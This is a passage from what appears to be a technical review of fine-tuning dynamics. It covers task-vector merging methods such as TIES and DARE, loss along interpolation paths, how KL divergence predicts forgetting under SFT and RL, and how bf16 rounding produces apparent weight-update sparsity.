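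A further penalty encourages locality. It has the form δᵀGδ, where G comes from a broad collection of images unrelated to any particular task. In the linear approximation, this equals the average squared change in the model's final activations on those images. It therefore penalizes updates that affect images in general much more than updates that affect only the task's own images.

Adding the students' displacements for eight tasks on ViT-B/32 produced a model with 88.3% accuracy, both at full strength and at the best scale. Linearized fine-tuning reached 77.4% at full strength and 78.9% at the best scale. The merged students also outperformed the merged teachers, probably because the students are ordinary networks, which fit individual tasks better.

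Sommariva and colleagues then tested the two ingredients separately. Matching the teacher mainly made the student more linear, and the penalty mainly made its updates more local. Each improved merging a great deal on its own, but the penalty alone came closer to matching the full method. Locality therefore seems to matter more than linearity, which supports Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' explanation.

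Subtraction is a partial exception. Subtracting a student's task vector cut accuracy on the task to 9.6%, about the same as with linearized fine-tuning, but two linearized methods that used information about the other tasks cut it to about 3%. The student method also triples training time, doubles memory use, and can't help with already-trained public checkpoints.

### Loss along the line between two models

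Scaling a displacement by values between 0 and 1 moves a model along the straight line between its starting weights and its fine-tuned weights. If the loss stays low along the whole line, partial updates are safe. If the loss rises in the middle above its value at both ends, researchers call the rise a barrier.

Wang measured the loss on 24 passages of Wikipedia text at eleven points along such lines. Some tests changed one block at a time, with everything else kept at the fine-tuned values, and others changed all the blocks together. For four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), changing a single block never raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats. Changing all the blocks together steadily reduced the loss towards the base end, where it was 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower than at the fine-tuned end. This means the base weights gave the correct next token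 a probability about 4% to 9% higher on average.

The other three models behaved very differently:

| Model | Largest rise from changing one block | Rise from changing all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 2.76 nats | 2.68 nats |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 nats | 6.7 to 7.8 nats |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 nats | 6.7 to 7.8 nats |

A rise of 2.68 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 15, and a rise of 6.7 nats divides it by about 800. Wang calls these rises barriers, but in the all-block tests the loss rises towards the base end, not in the middle. This is odd, because a base model should predict Wikipedia text about as well as the models trained from it, or better.

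The likely explanation is that the far end of the line was not the real base model. A model's token embeddings and output layer lie outside its blocks, so if they stayed at their fine-tuned values, the last point would combine base blocks with fine-tuned input and output layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, nearly all of the rise came from the last block, next to the output layer, while blocks 2 to 14 could be changed individually with almost no effect. The large rises therefore probably show that some parts of the models are not interchangeable, but they don't establish that a barrier separates two working models. Wang's conclusion still describes loss measurements along such paths as future work, so these results need independent confirmation.

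Behavior doesn't necessarily change in proportion to the distance moved, even when accuracy stays nearly flat along the line between two models. *Altair-Nidhogg*, which studies a multiple-choice model, compares specialists with an ordinary fine-tune of the same released model. If skills grew in proportion to distance, the halfway point to each specialist would have 50% of that specialist's extra skill. It had 83% for sorting personnel requests, 77% for handling renamed options, 75% for long texts and 33% for resisting misleading instructions in the text. Accuracy dipped by only 0.7 percentage points along the line between two ordinary fine-tunes with different random seeds.

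### What happens when several updates interfere?

Two popular methods try to reduce interference by removing parts of each task vector. TIES, which Yadav and colleagues proposed in 2023, has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest entries, for example the top 20% by size, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive and the negative entries separately, and choose the sign with the larger total.
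3. Average the entries that have the chosen sign, ignore the others, and multiply the result by λ.

If three vectors have the entries 5, 3 and −6 for some weight after trimming, the positive entries total 8 and the negative entry has magnitude 6. TIES therefore keeps the positive entries and averages them to get 4, whereas a plain sum would give 2.

DARE, proposed by Yu and colleagues in 2024, sets each entry of the update vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which keeps each entry's average value the same. With p = 0.9, the remaining entries become ten times as large and the whole vector becomes about √10, or 3.2, times as long. The new vector still moves the model about the full original distance in the original direction, but it also moves it about three times that distance in a perpendicular direction. DARE can therefore work only if the perpendicular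 movement has little effect on the model's behavior.

*Altair-Nidhogg* compares both methods with simpler ones, using four specialists. It measures each specialist's gain over an ordinary fine-tune and reports how much of that gain the merged model keeps on average:

| Method | Specialist gain kept | 95% interval | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the specialists (λ = 0.25) | 52% | 38% to 64% | +1.7 points |
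| Full sum (λ = 1) | 42% | 3% to 63% | −9.0 points |
| TIES, keeping the top 20% (λ = 1) | 64% | 50% to 76% | +1.5 points |
| One model trained on all the data | 120% | 104% to 162% | +0.3 points |

TIES did much better than the full sum, but its last step takes an average, so it is fairer to compare it with the average of the specialists. Its advantage over that average was 12 percentage points, and the intervals overlap. None of the models had trained on support tickets written in a mixture of languages, and on these the full sums, TIES and DARE at λ = 1 lost up to 7.7 points of accuracy. Training one model on all the data kept far more of the gains than any merge did.

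The failure of the full sum may have a simple geometric cause. Each task vector here is a specialist minus the same ordinary fine-tune. Suppose the ordinary fine-tune is c + n₀ and the specialists are c + n₁ to c + n₄, where c is common to all five and the n's, which differ from run to run, are perpendicular and equal in length. The task vectors are then n₁ − n₀, n₂ − n₀ and so on. Because they all contain −n₀, any two have a cosine of 0.5 even if the specialists learned nothing in common beyond c, and the measured average was 0.45.

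Adding a quarter of each vector to the ordinary fine-tune gives c + (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)/4. The n₀ cancels, and the run-specific part is half as long as in a single fine-tune. Adding all four vectors in full gives c + n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ − 3n₀, where the run-specific part is √13 (about 3.6) times as long as in a single fine-tune. This would explain why the average slightly improved general accuracy while the full sum damaged it.

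It would also explain why DARE couldn't repair the sum. Random removal leaves the average of each entry unchanged, so the excess −3n₀ remains. In its best setting, DARE scored 0.4 points lower than the plain sum on general accuracy. Sign conflicts, which TIES is meant to resolve, were uncommon. The large entries of the specialists' vectors agreed in sign 88% of the time, though the shared −n₀ inflates that figure too.

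These results suggest that updates are partly redundant. Most individual entries are unnecessary, since TIES discarded 80% of each vector and still kept most of the gain. But the largest entries account for a disproportionate share of the movement. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest 20% would hold about 65% of the squared length. The overall size of the update also matters. Dropping 90% of the entries at random without enlarging the rest left the merged model with only 22% of the gain.

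These results all come from one small model and synthetic data. Changing the seed for just one specialist changed the retained gain by up to 8 percentage points for the average and up to 23 for the full sum. Before running the main experiments, the researchers turned published explanations of merging into ten numerical predictions, and seven of them failed.

### Combining updates from different starting models

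All of the merging experiments above used fine-tunes of a single starting model. This matters because networks with different starting points may have their hidden units in different orders. For example, the two hidden units of the network 2·f(5x) + 4·f(x), from the discussion of symmetry, can swap places without changing its outputs. Halfway between the original and swapped versions, all four weights are 3, and the network computes 6·f(3x), which is generally a different function. Similarly, an update to the first unit of one network may correspond to an update to the second unit of another, so adding it without reordering the units changes the wrong part. If the architectures differ, the two lists of weights may not even have the same length.

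Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid the problem by comparing changes in outputs. They work with models like CLIP that turn images and text into vectors, and measure how well an image matches a caption by the cosine between their vectors. For a fixed set of images and captions, they record how much fine-tuning changed each cosine. The resulting table has one row per image and one column per caption, whichever model produced it, so tables from different models can be compared and added.

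They made these tables for six models and eight tasks. Tables from different models that learned the same task had a mean cosine of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for tables from one model that learned different tasks. This difference holds only on average, since two satellite-image tasks had a cosine of 0.573 within one model. Some agreement across models is also unsurprising, because models that learn the same labels should all move images closer to the correct captions, even if they compute the answers differently.

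To transfer a skill, Park and Cho use regression to find a change to the receiving model's last layer that reproduces the desired table. This requires the task's class names and some unlabeled images, but neither labels nor the other model's weights. Transferring two tasks learned by two other models raised accuracy on those tasks by 18.1 and 11.6 points, which was 80% and 74% of the gain from using tables from the receiving model's own fine-tunes. The transfer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a general image test, by about two points. Random tables of the same size produced no gain. Subtracting a task learned by another model lowered accuracy on that task by 35.2 points and on the general test by 4.5.

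## Does a model that moves further forget more?

When training runs differ only in learning rate, those that move the model further usually make it forget more. Distance in weights predicts forgetting poorly across different kinds of training. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs predicts it better, though the evidence outside a toy experiment is mixed.

### Penalties for moving away

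Early methods for preventing forgetting assumed that a model would keep its old skills if its weights stayed close to their old values. The penalty that Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed charges the same price for movement in every direction. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), charges more for parameters that matter to the old task. It minimizes

new-task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

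where θ* stands for the weights after training on the old task, Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for parameter i, calculated on old-task data, and λ sets the overall strength.

In the earlier example with Fisher entries of 100 and 0.01, a short move along the sensitive axis produced a KL of 0.5 nats, while a move ten times as long along the insensitive axis produced only 0.005. With λ = 1, the EWC penalties for these moves are also 0.5 and 0.005, because EWC uses the small-move formula for KL on the old task, without the interactions between parameters. A plain penalty of half the squared distance would be 0.005 for the short move and 0.5 for the long one. EWC therefore measures forgetting by the change in the model's outputs on old tasks, which it estimates from the change in the weights.

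EWC needs data from the old task, but a language model has too many old tasks to list. A predictor of forgetting that needs only new-task data would be much more practical.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim to have found one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on math problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task they compared SFT with RL across many combinations of settings. RL rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Other models wrote the example answers for SFT (DeepSeek R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry).

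For the language models, forgetting meant a lower average score on six unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. For the robot, it meant a lower success rate at opening and closing drawers. To avoid comparing a well-tuned method with a badly tuned one, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning and forgetting. Models trained with RL improved on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones, while those trained with SFT lost old abilities as they improved, most sharply on math.

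They then built a small experiment that they could repeat thousands of times. A three-layer network takes a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on both this task and recognizing items of clothing, using 500 pictures for each task. They then fine-tuned it on only the digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

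One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints from partway through training. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

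| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Output probabilities, total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

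The changes in output were measured on the digits, the new task. The Fisher-weighted distance did much worse, even though it used inputs from the old task and is the distance that EWC penalizes. Many of these models had probably moved too far for the small-move formula to hold. The table leaves out the Euclidean length of the displacement, so it has no figure for relative change, the most common measure in work on fine-tuning.

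The R² of 0.96 is high partly because KL and forgetting both tend to grow during a run, so checkpoints from a single run would fit a curve well even if neither caused the other. Comparisons between runs are more informative. SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL, as did SFT runs with different labels. When forgetting was plotted against the change in activations, the methods followed separate curves.

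For the language models, the KL fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, which is plausible but untested. The table covers only the toy network, so we can't compare 0.71 with an R² for weight distance in the same language models.

They also changed the KL deliberately. For each digit, they calculated the mixture of correct labels closest in KL to the starting model's predictions, then ran SFT on labels drawn from that mixture. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. In this experiment, then, RL's advantage came from the answers the model learned to give.

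The oracle test doesn't isolate KL as the cause of forgetting. Labels that resemble the starting model's own predictions probably also require smaller changes in weights and activations, so several distances would have shrunk together. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger KL on the new task should damage old skills. Their one clue is that, in the toy network, the training steps that changed KL most also tended to point more directly towards higher loss on clothing.

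### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a model answers a question with A, which is wrong, 60% of the time. It gives two correct answers, B and C, 30% and 10% of the time. There are many ways to make it always correct:

| | A (wrong) | B | C | KL(new‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 nats |
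| Trained on B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 nats |
| Trained on C alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 nats |

If we sample from the starting model and discard the wrong answers, B and C remain in their original ratio of 3 to 1. No other always-correct distribution has a lower KL(new‖base), because

KL(new‖base) = −ln(starting probability of a correct answer) + KL(new‖base's correct answers)

The first term is −ln 0.4 = 0.92 nats for any perfectly accurate model. The second is zero only if the ratio of B to C stays the same. For an outside expert who always writes C, the second term is ln 4 = 1.39 nats.

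SFT moves the model toward the expert's answers, wherever they are. RL can reinforce only answers the model produces, and the model produces C once in ten attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL (the usual kind for language models) converges to the accurate distribution with the lowest KL(new‖base). The proof requires the possible models to form a mathematically convenient family, which neural networks generally don't, and the errors at successive steps to shrink fast enough.

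Ordinary gradient steps can miss that minimum even in the example above. Suppose training directly adjusts three scores, one per answer, which the model turns into probabilities. Each correct answer's score rises in proportion to how often the model gives it, so B's score at first rises three times as fast as C's. By the time the model is 99% accurate, B has a probability of about 0.95 and C about 0.04. The KL is then 1.02 nats, while the lowest possible at that accuracy is 0.86. The model still ends up much closer to its starting point than it would after training on C alone, so it is safer to say that this kind of training tends to stay close than that it finds the closest solution.

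The theorem concerns KL(new‖base), whereas the best predictor in the table is KL(base‖new). In the example, KL(base‖new) is infinite for all three accurate models, because the starting model sometimes answers A and they never do. As in the "Paris" example, it keeps rising as training removes the last of A's probability. For a model that keeps B and C at 3 to 1, it is 3.5 nats when A's probability is 0.001 and 7.6 nats when it is one in a million.

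The formula for the oracle labels also uses this order, so if we take it literally, every perfectly accurate distribution is infinitely far from the start. The test is still valid, because if we hold A at any small fixed probability, the same 3-to-1 split is closest to the start under both orders. In the toy experiment, the two orders also predicted forgetting almost equally well.

RL also pushes the model away from wrong answers, which SFT doesn't do, and this could explain its advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two explanations separately on the chemistry questions. An RL method that learned only from the model's own correct answers kept old skills about as well as GRPO, a common RL algorithm that also learns from the wrong ones. A method that used wrong answers written by another model behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether the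 model also trains on mistakes.

### When a nearby target isn't enough

Closeness to the starting model does not seem to be all that matters for forgetting. If it were, one round of SFT on that model's own correct answers should cause little forgetting, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that it caused much more than RL did for a similar gain on the new task. The paper tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game.

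SFT on a larger model's answers was worse still. Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points on general knowledge and lost 38.5 on other tasks, whereas with GRPO it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. But when Chen and colleagues had the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy it reached with the larger model's answers, and the model forgot little or nothing.

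One possible explanation is that the model overshoots the target. If the saved answer to a question is B, repeated training on it pushes B's probability towards 1, past the 0.75 that would keep the model closest to its start. Fresh samples would sometimes include C and correct this. The learning rate may also have contributed. When SFT on the model's own answers used a tenth of the default rate, the model forgot less, but it also learned less, even with ten passes through the data.

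Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from their RL runs, and forgetting hardly changed except when the Llama models learned instruction following. They did not always find the link between KL and forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues reported.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason why SFT on new data alone could erase old behavior. They treat the model as a mixture, with a share β for old behavior and 1 − β for new. If old and new outputs never overlap, the SFT loss is

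ln(1/(1 − β)) + a term that doesn't depend on β

The first term is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats when β is one half and zero when β is zero. Training therefore drives β, the old share, to zero, even if the model represents the old behavior perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old task, the best β becomes λ.

In the same setting, RL keeps the old behavior, but largely because the comparison uses an RL target that includes the old behavior and an SFT target that consists only of new data. In practice, a KL penalty towards the starting model would add the old behavior to the RL target, but Chen and colleagues found that RL mostly retained old skills without one. A language model also gets different prompts for different tasks, so it can give new answers to chemistry questions without taking probability away from its answers about code.

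### Where KL and forgetting come apart

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the KL prediction on models that learn new facts from documents. They trained on 5,000 invented news passages or 3,226 biomedical texts. For each combination of model and dataset, they correlated the KL on the training text with the loss of two older skills:

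| Model | Training text | Instruction following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that each correlation is based on only six points. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, so none of the eight is distinguishable from zero. The biomedical text also caused less forgetting overall, which left less variation for KL to predict. Still, if KL predicted forgetting as well here as in the language models of *RL's Razor*, three negative correlations out of eight would be surprising.

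Their KL penalty gives more direct evidence, which is also mixed. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on the news passages, its math score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty and only to 36.2 with it. But the model also scored lower on questions about the news with the penalty (37.4) than without it (44.6). The penalty barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose math score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without it and to 27.6 with it.

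A different use of KL worked better. Padmanabhan and colleagues had the starting model predict each sentence given the preceding text, then trained a copy to match those predictions without that text. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 44.2 on the news questions, compared with 40.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 44.3 on math. This supports choosing a target near the starting model, although the researchers also picked this method's learning rate to limit forgetting.

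KL on the new task is a single number, so it can't identify which old skills will get worse. In these experiments, fine-tuning usually did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Qwen2.5-7B had gained 23.5 points on instruction following from post-training and lost 14.9 of them when it learned the news passages. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it had gained 1.2 points and lost 1.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained behavior.

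Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a more direct contradiction. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and found that the RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL from the base model was larger. They measured KL on the old tasks, where the link between KL and forgetting should be strongest.

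However, this is weak evidence against *RL's Razor*. It comes from one model, and the paper gives no KL values. The RL run also started from the SFT model instead of the base model, so the experiment shows what RL does after SFT and doesn't test which method forgets less from the same starting point.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL preserves the model's internal circuits, the sets of attention heads that produce its answers, better than SFT does. The RL model's circuit contained 68% of the heads in the base model's circuit, and the SFT model's contained 52%. But the RL circuit used 51% of all heads in the model and the SFT circuit used 46%, so random circuits of the same sizes would, on average, contain 51% and 46% of the base circuit's heads. RL's overlap is clearly above chance, while SFT's is only slightly above it.

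Limiting which parameters can change doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. In the earlier model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an update confined to w₂ still changes the output for every input where x₂ isn't zero. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, LoRA reduced forgetting in most cases, but usually also reduced learning somewhat. But when Qwen2.5-7B trained on biomedical text, LoRA lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 53.7 to 48.8, while the score after full fine-tuning was 54.1. On the news passages, lowering the learning rate gave the same protection without LoRA. Full fine-tuning at the lower rate slightly outperformed LoRA on the news questions, math and instruction following.

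### How much of SFT's forgetting comes from tuning choices?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that published comparisons exaggerate SFT's forgetting by using settings that favor the new task. They repeated four comparisons from Chen and colleagues with three random seeds each, then changed only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples per training step. Each cell gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on old tasks, in percentage points:

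| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

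The gentler settings removed at least 81% of the forgetting in every case. On general knowledge, models trained with them also learned the new task better. GRPO still did better in some comparisons, especially with the smaller model. It used a single configuration per task, so tuning it might have widened its lead.

Joshi and colleagues compared SFT more fully with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method in which the model writes an answer and learns to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy of itself that can see a correct example. They tuned both methods for learning and retention on Qwen2.5-7B. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, the two were about equal.

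SDFT was clearly better on questions from the US bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on old tasks, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Among runs that lost at most 3 points on old tasks, the best SDFT run gained 18.5 and the best SFT run gained 7.3. SDFT also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. A model can therefore learn without much forgetting even if its training is not on-policy, but on-policy training can give a better trade-off on some tasks and makes a bad choice of settings less harmful.

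Much of the measured loss may occur because models lose the ability to produce usable answers while keeping the underlying knowledge. At the highest learning rate, scores across tasks and methods fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require written answers and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. A benchmark suite with more written answers will therefore tend to show more forgetting for the same displacement.

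Tuning does not explain away the result in *RL's Razor* as easily, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared each method's best trade-offs over a range of settings. The two papers also report different results for SFT itself. Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the chemistry questions with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found that reaching high accuracy came with a substantial loss of old skills at every size. Joshi and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model and set of questions and found almost no loss. Their learning rate and batch size were within the range that Shenfeld and colleagues list for their main experiments. The example answers may have differed, since Joshi and colleagues took their data from another paper by Shenfeld's group. The cause of the disagreement will remain unknown until someone trains on both sets of answers with the same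 settings.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a way to identify harmful runs without testing old skills. They tracked how far the weights had moved, in absolute and relative terms, using the sum of the changes, their Euclidean length and the largest single change. None of these measures noticeably separated the runs that forgot badly from those that did not. This is surprising because, on tool use, the random-sign estimate implies that a run that lost 10.7 points on old tasks moved about 2.5 times as far as one that lost 1.4. The first run had five times the learning rate and a quarter as many steps. Joshi and colleagues give no figures for the distances, so we can't tell whether the estimate was wrong or the other settings obscured the difference. They also don't report the KL from the starting model on the new task, which *RL's Razor* predicts would separate the runs.

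## Do reinforcement learning and supervised training move models differently?

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually moves a model's weights much less than supervised fine-tuning does, and it leaves many more of the stored weights unchanged. These weights stay the same mostly because RL uses small learning rates and the number format they are stored in rounds small changes away. The two methods' updates also tend to point in different directions, but the comparisons so far don't establish that the training objective is the cause.

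### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by at most 0.00001. The SFT stages left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, while the RL stages left 68.5% to 96.0%. These are some of the RL results:

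| Model | Training method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2-7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral-7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 96.0% |

Mukherjee and colleagues count the on-policy methods GRPO, PPO and PRIME as RL, along with DPO and KTO, which learn from answers collected in advance and labeled as better or worse. Most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights didn't change, even after more than 8,000 RL steps with no SFT stage first. The changes appeared in every layer and almost every matrix, and only the normalization weights stayed almost entirely fixed.

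Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights would be enough. Starting again from the original model, they froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged and trained the rest with the same data and settings. The second model performed at least as well as the first, with average scores of 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. It also had nearly the same weights as the first, with 94.0% that matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

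The frozen weights match automatically, which inflates the overall match between the weights. If the PRIME run left 77% of weights unchanged, as the released model did, only about 59% of the weights that could move ended up in the same place. The accuracy result is better evidence, and it suggests that the model did not need whatever small changes the other weights had undergone.

### What rounding hides

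Most released models store their weights in bf16, which has 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that starts at one of these values must drift about 0.00006 before it rounds to another. At a learning rate of 0.000001, common in RL, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction. If the steps have random signs, the typical drift doesn't reach 0.00006 until about step 3,700.

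Even this assumes that the training program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up. If it stores only bf16 values, a step of 0.000001 is rounded away every time training repeats it. This rounding kept most weights fixed in Altaf's early fine-tuning runs, although none of those runs used on-policy RL.

Suppose a program does keep a 32-bit copy and takes 1,000 steps with random signs. For weights near 0.02, the expected results are:

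| Learning rate | Typical drift | Weights with the same bf16 value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 95% |
| 0.000003 | 0.00009 | 48% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00032 | 15% |
| 0.00002 | 0.00063 | 8% |

The calculation does not distinguish between RL and SFT, yet its results range from figures typical of RL to figures typical of SFT. It can also explain why the normalization weights barely changed. These weights are often near 1, where bf16 values are at least 0.004 apart, so at the lowest learning rate it takes about 2,000 steps in the same direction to change one.

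Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, observed this rounding during training. They used GRPO on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, so the optimizer computed a change for nearly every weight, but about 99% of the weights kept the same bf16 value. The share of unchanged weights is for single steps, so it isn't comparable with the start-to-finish figures from Mukherjee and colleagues.

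The learning rate in these runs rose from zero over the first 20 steps, and the share of unchanged weights was lowest around step 20, as the rounding explanation predicts. In a separate sweep, higher learning rates also left fewer weights unchanged. But RL became unstable above about 0.000005, which limits it to the learning rates at which rounding hides the most changes. In the most direct test, which Miahi and Belilovsky recount from *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained entirely with 32-bit numbers, and the unchanged weights disappeared.

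In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise removed most of the apparent sparsity (the share of unchanged weights) by raising the learning rate. They also criticized the fixed tolerance of 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring bf16 values are closer together than that, so a test with this tolerance can miss a change in a weight's stored value. Their own test detects any such change.

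The share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the test. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed tolerance and found that 77.4% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, were unchanged after RL. With a different test, Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% for the same model.

The gap between RL and SFT remains wide under the stricter test. RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged across a dozen checkpoints, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged across three. The two lowest RL figures came from ProRL, an unusually long run of more than 3,000 steps, and its successor. But the comparison doesn't control for step size, because the SFT checkpoints are released models whose developers chose their own settings, while Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for their own RL runs.

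### Do separate RL runs change the same weights?

If RL training tends to change certain weights, separate runs from the same starting model should change many of the same ones. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on different data and with different recipes. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one changed. The index averaged 0.58 for the query matrix in one block, compared with 0.43 for random selections of the same sizes. If every run changed the same number of weights, about 73% of those changed in one run also changed in another, compared with 60% by chance.

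Mukherjee and colleagues found an overlap that exceeded chance by a larger margin. In two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Rounding alone could produce much of this agreement, because small weights need less drift to reach a new bf16 value and the same weights are small at the start of every run. In a hypothetical model with half its weights near 0.005 and half near 0.02, two unrelated runs of 1,000 random steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 would each change about 63% of the smaller weights and 5% of the larger ones, or 34% overall. But 58% of the weights changed in one run would also change in the other. These figures are close to those from Mukherjee and colleagues, although the model would learn nothing in either run. A fairer chance level would compare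 weights of the same size.

Real RL updates depend strongly on weight size. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 73% of the weights changed by RL were among the smallest 30% in their matrix. By their figures, RL changed about 68% of the smallest 30% of weights and 11% of the rest, while SFT changed 98% and 90%.

The size of the weights may not fully explain which ones change. Zhu and colleagues also found that the changed weights formed stripes along the rows or columns of attention matrices. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in the same places. Rounding would produce them only if small weights were concentrated in certain rows or columns, or if the drift was larger there.

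To test whether a model's starting weights determine which of them RL changes, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. They rotated the value and output matrices in both layers, and in one of them also reordered the attention heads. After RL, the positions of changed weights in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only about as much as expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in the untouched layers.

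This is good evidence that the positions depend on how the starting weights are arranged, but it doesn't show which feature of the arrangement is responsible. A rotation mixes weights together, so it also changes which positions hold small ones. Reordering heads moves weights to new positions, so a position-by-position comparison would find less agreement even if training changed the same weights.

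### Does RL avoid the principal directions?

Zhu and colleagues explain their findings with a "Three-Gate Theory":

1. Each RL step keeps the model's outputs close to those before the step.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers these small updates away from the principal directions.
3. The bf16 format hides the smallest changes, so the updates look sparse.

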